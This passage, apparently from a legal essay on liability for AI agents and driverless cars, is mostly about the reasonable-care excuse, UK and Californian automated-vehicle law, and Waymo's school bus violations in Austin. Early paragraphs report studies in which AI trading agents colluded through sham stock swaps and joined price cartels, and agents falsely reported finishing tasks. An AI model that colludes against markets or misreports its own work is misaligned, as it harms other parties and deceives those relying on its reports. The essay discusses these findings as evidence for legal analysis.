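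An agent's behaviour also depends on the other agents it deals with. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulation of the coffee trade, two GPT-6 Astra agents under pressure to meet a revenue target swapped stock at absurd prices in every run to inflate their sales. When the other trader was Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Astra proposed such a swap on the first day, but Sonnet declined. A developer that had tested its agent only with honest counterparties might never have seen the problem.

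Someone may be able to find out whether an agent tends to break rules. Keane cannot run a simulation, but she can read published results, and Crateworks and Harrow Labs can run their own simulations. They would need to do this for each new version. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported in May that Claude Opus 4.8 joined price cartels less often than earlier models. A few months later, Opus 5 joined or proposed cartels in every competitive run. A deployer that relied on Opus 4.8's record when switching to Opus 5 would have been careless.

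### Where the excuse survives

The reasonable-care excuse is largely lost for facts that were easy to check, but only by the person who should have arranged the check. If Crateworks had switched off a check without Keane's knowledge, Crateworks would lose the excuse and Keane would keep it. The same applies to a blind spot in the model. Harrow Labs might have found it with proper testing, and Crateworks could have added a different kind of check, but Keane would probably have seen only a long record of successful checks.

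The excuse still applies to facts that no available check would reveal, so long as the court considers only checks that were available and worth their cost when the goods went out. If nobody could have found the lead without destroying the jar, Porter's speed and patience make no difference. The excuse will cover fewer violations as new checks become affordable. It may soon stop covering copied signatures, for example, but still cover stolen logins.

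The excuse also still applies to events outside anyone's control, unless a physical precaution such as a seal or lock would have been worth buying. But it was never much use where the law is unclear, and better legal research will not create a defence that the courts do not recognise.

Keane would still have to prove that her case was one of these. Porter's own account would not be enough. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that reported finishing tasks when the state of the system showed otherwise. Records from the tools, such as the laboratory's reply or the time-stamped result of a comparison, would be better evidence. If Crateworks does not keep such records, Keane's defence could fail even though it should have succeeded.

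## Traffic offences by driverless cars

Lawmakers have already had to apply strict liability rules to AI agents on the road. Many traffic offences require no proof of fault, as the speeding cases from Ontario and Kansas showed, but a driverless car has no human driver to fine.

Police in San Bruno, California, were looking for drunk drivers one Saturday in September 2025 when a taxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They pulled it over and found nobody at the wheel. According to Newsday, they wrote no ticket because their "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'". Rapid City Post's *California police pull over a self-driving Waymo for an illegal U-turn* explained that state law let them ticket only a driver or operator for a moving violation.

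### The person in the driving seat

A driverless car may still carry someone who could take the wheel, and a legislature has to decide whether that person is responsible for how the car drives. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, published a joint report on this question in January 2022. They first distinguished features that help a driver from features that drive the car. The Scottish Law Commission's *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced* (2022) gives adaptive cruise control as an example of a feature that only helps. A regulator would decide which features were safe enough to count as self-driving.

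While an authorised self-driving feature is on, the person in the driving seat would legally be a "user-in-charge" rather than the driver, and prosecutors could not charge her with offences arising from the driving. *The Law Commission publishes Automated Vehicles report* (McCormick, 2022) lists dangerous driving, careless driving, speeding and running a red light among these offences. She would keep a driver's other duties, such as having insurance.

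When the Law Commission announced the report, it expected that nobody in such a car would have to watch the road while the car was driving itself. The immunity is fair because someone who is legally allowed to read a book while her car drives has no fair chance to stop it running a red light. Hart's objection to punishing people who could not have avoided breaking the law therefore applies fully to her. Requiring her to watch the road anyway would work badly, since people who supervise a reliable machine soon stop paying attention.

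The Kansas judges convicted Baker, the driver whose cruise control stuck, holding that he could not escape his obligation by delegating it to a machine. Under the Commissions' scheme he would still be the driver, because cruise control only assists. But a driver who used an authorised self-driving feature could delegate the obligation, because a regulator had approved the machine and a company had agreed to answer for it. Keane has no such approval to rely on, since only Crateworks has vouched for Porter.

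Parliament adopted the main idea in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. With some exceptions, a user-in-charge does not commit an offence arising from the way the vehicle is driven. The immunity can also last for a moment after she takes over. If the car is speeding when it hands back control, she is protected from a speeding charge that results from what the car did. She loses that protection if her own driving after the handover also contributed by falling below the standard of "a careful and competent driver", which is a test of fault.

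SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains that every authorised vehicle must have a company responsible for how it drives, and that a public register will name that company. If the car can travel without anyone on board who could take over, a licensed operator must also oversee it. The Act provides for three civil sanctions against these companies, none of which is a criminal conviction. These are compliance notices, which order a company to fix a failure; redress notices, which order it to make up for the effects; and monetary penalties.

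Nobody can yet say how well the immunity works. It was not in force when the Act became law, and Carrilho's summary, updated in September 2026, gives 2027 as the government's target for full implementation.

### Notices to the manufacturer

California had already passed a law to address the San Bruno problem, AB 1777, when the officers stopped the taxi, but it did not take effect until July 1, 2026. LegiScan's *Bill Text* shows that an early draft would have required police to cite the manufacturer for a violation by a car that was driving itself. Under the final version, an officer who sees an apparent violation may instead issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". According to Plural Policy, the notice must identify the alleged violation and when and where it happened. The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) states that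 an officer may tell the car's remote operator that a notice will be sent to the manufacturer.

The change of wording matters because a citation accuses someone of breaking the law and usually ends in a fine, whereas a notice starts an inquiry by California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The DMV, which issues the permits that driverless cars need, told reporters that it would investigate each notice and decide what the manufacturer had to correct (The Washington Times, 2026). If the manufacturer could not correct the problem, the DMV could restrict, suspend or revoke its permit.

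Land Line reports that critics complained AB 1777 does not specify what happens to a company that receives a notice or fails to report one to the department. In the same article, Phil Ting, the assembly member behind the bill, replies that enough data would let the department track safety and adjust permits. The critics are right about the text of the law, though the department's permit powers partly fill the gap.

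The department may already have made serious use of those powers. According to a letter from NHTSA (2026), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems in June 2026 because its cars could enter closed freeway construction zones and keep driving at speed. The Albanian news site Albeu (2026) reports that the department barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November after its cars had driven into closed sections. Albeu does not mention police notices, so the ban, if the report is right, may not have come from the new procedure.

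### School buses in Austin

The authorities in Austin, Texas, were able to ticket Waymo. Texas drivers must stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and stay stopped. From September 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for the Austin school district's buses and then drove past them. The district recorded the violations with cameras on its buses and issued $300 tickets, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

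Waymo described the cause in the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA. Its software already had features to stop a car from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. A car waiting for a school bus could now calculate that it was obstructing the bus, and drive on to get out of the way. Waymo estimated that all 3,067 cars with the new software had the defect.

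The first known case came on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and on October 30 a company committee decided to release a fix ahead of the normal schedule. Every affected car had the fix by November 17. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect and reported no collisions.

The violations continued, and on November 24 Topka (2025), an NHTSA official, noted in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* that the district had documented 19. She asked whether Waymo would keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school, as the district had requested. Waymo refused. It believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district had counted 20 citations by December 1, according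 to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, and 24 violations by mid-January, according to Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo's December 10 recall could not have helped, because it covered an update that every car already had.

One of the later violations had a different immediate cause, a remote assistant's mistake. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and the assistant answered "No". The car then drove past the extended stop arms. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, adds that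 five other vehicles passed the same bus during that stop.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has not yet determined the probable cause. NHTSA, which had been investigating since October 2025, opened a new "recall query" covering 2,895 cars on November 6, 2026. It will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the incidents after it. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that, according to NHTSA, most of the incidents came after the date Waymo gave for completing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

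Most of the incidents came after the software fix, so the fix did not end the problem, but it may have reduced it. NHTSA keeps the totals confidential, and the defective software was in wide use for only about two months before the fix. Suppose Waymo's cars passed 20 buses in those two months and 30 in the following ten. Most of the incidents would have come after the fix, even though the rate had fallen from ten a month to three.

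### The same mistake in every car

The car that slowed to 5 mph on September 22 had reacted to the bus. The fault lay in how its software ranked two aims: staying stopped for a school bus and keeping out of its way. Looking at the bus again would not have changed the ranking. All 3,067 cars with the same software shared this fault, so they were no more independent of one another than repeated readings of a certificate by one model.

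Human drivers make mistakes separately, so if one misunderstands the rule about school buses, the next probably doesn't. A faulty software release can put the same fault in thousands of cars within weeks. But Waymo also corrected its school bus fault in all 3,000 cars in less than two weeks, faster than any driving school could retrain that many people.

Parking offences show the same pattern with less at stake. Austin had given Waymo 83 parking tickets since 2024, totalling $9,325, according to Digital Trends' *Waymo’s driverless cars keep getting parking tickets in Austin*. Of these, 64 were for stopping in tow-away zones. An officer who tickets one car for this has found a fault that probably affects many others, so the information is worth more than the average fine of about $112.

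Tirelessness is therefore a reason to expect more care before a release and closer monitoring afterwards. In December 2025 Waymo tested its software with the Austin district's own buses. If it could have run a similar test before the August release, and the test would have exposed the fault, the cost per car would have been tiny across 3,067 cars. The recall report does not describe the tests that release had passed. Waymo's monitoring did detect the first incident, even though nobody had issued a ticket for it.

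The January incident shows a limit to what monitoring by the car itself can achieve. The system stopped and checked, but it checked by asking a person, who may have been careless or had a poor view. Either way, Waymo decided how much weight to give the answer, and a proper system might have kept the car stopped when the answer conflicted with what its cameras detected.

### Who was at fault, and when

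The Austin tickets went to Waymo, which developed the software, owned the cars and ran the service, rather than to passengers. Ticketing the company avoids the hardest cases under the food laws, where a user such as Keane may be convicted for a setting she could neither see nor change. One of the usual reasons for penalising principals is that they can reduce the risk, and this applies especially well to Waymo because nobody else could change the software.

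Whether Waymo was blameless depends on the date. If no reasonable test would have revealed the defect, the violation on September 22 was nobody's fault. By October 30 Waymo knew the cause, but it kept its cars on the road while the fix was pending, and they were still receiving citations for the same behaviour on November 14. It could have kept them away from school routes for those two weeks, though the lost fares have to be weighed against the risk to children. After the fix, Waymo had some reason to think the problem was solved, but that reason grew weaker with each new report from the district.

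A $300 ticket costs the same for a first violation, which may have been blameless, as for one after repeated warnings. This hardly matters when the fine is so small, but it would matter a great deal if each ticket were a conviction for endangering a child.

The British sanctions and the Californian notices are more corrective. They aim mainly to get the company to change how its cars drive, and they do not require anyone to declare it a criminal. Even withdrawing a permit need not condemn the company. A driver whose eyesight fails can lose her licence although she has done nothing wrong, because other people should not have to bear the risk. Withdrawing a permit from a company that cannot stop its cars from passing school buses can be justified in the same way, whether or not the company was careless.

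A notice of noncompliance answers much of the blamelessness objection, but it does not express the condemnation that a conviction would. If a company knew its cars were dangerous and kept them running to protect its income, a notice would be far too weak a response. A legislature that uses notices for ordinary errors therefore still needs an offence that requires proof of fault for such cases.

### Are companies getting off lightly?

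*New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* reports that driverless cars had broken the rules of the road and, unlike human drivers, had "gotten away with it". In Texas, a human driver who illegally passes a school bus faces a fine of up to $1,250 and may have her licence suspended, according to Pratt (2026) in *TxDOT urges drivers to reduce speeds, eliminate distractions near campuses*. If Waymo paid $300 for each of the 24 violations the district counted, it paid $7,200. A person who committed 24 such violations in five months would probably no longer be allowed to drive. In Georgia, where Atlanta's schools recorded six violations, a legislator has raised the same difficulty with applying fines and licence suspensions when a car has no driver, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026).

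Part of this comparison is unfair to Waymo. The $300 tickets came from the school district, and a human driver caught only by a bus camera may well have received the same ticket. The 24 violations also came from a fleet, which drives far more than one person does. A fair comparison would compare Waymo's rate of violations per school bus encountered with that of human drivers in Austin. Waymo claims to do better on such a measure, but that is its own assessment. Five other vehicles also passed the bus on January 12, which suggests that human drivers often break this rule, though a single stop is weak evidence.

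In principle, a regulator can also be much harder on a company than a court can be on a driver. Suspending a company's permit is a far heavier measure than suspending one person's licence, because it can take thousands of cars off the road at once and cost the company far more income than any traffic fine.

The complaint about delay is more convincing. A driver with a suspended licence cannot legally drive while she disputes the suspension or takes lessons. Waymo kept operating during school hours after the district asked it to stop, and NHTSA opened its inquiry into the fix almost a year after Waymo finished installing it. The district's letter, quoted by Government Technology, described a car that passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Requiring the fleet to avoid stopped school buses, or to stay away from them at the start and end of the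 school day, would not have depended on finding that anyone was to blame.

Companies could face large penalties without being convicted. A legislature could set civil penalties that rise with the number of earlier violations, so that a company would pay much more for the 24th than for the first. This would give the company a strong reason to look for a fault across its whole fleet after the first ticket. If prosecutors thought Waymo's decision to keep driving during school hours was negligent, they could use the district's letter and the dates of the later violations as evidence, and would not need strict liability.
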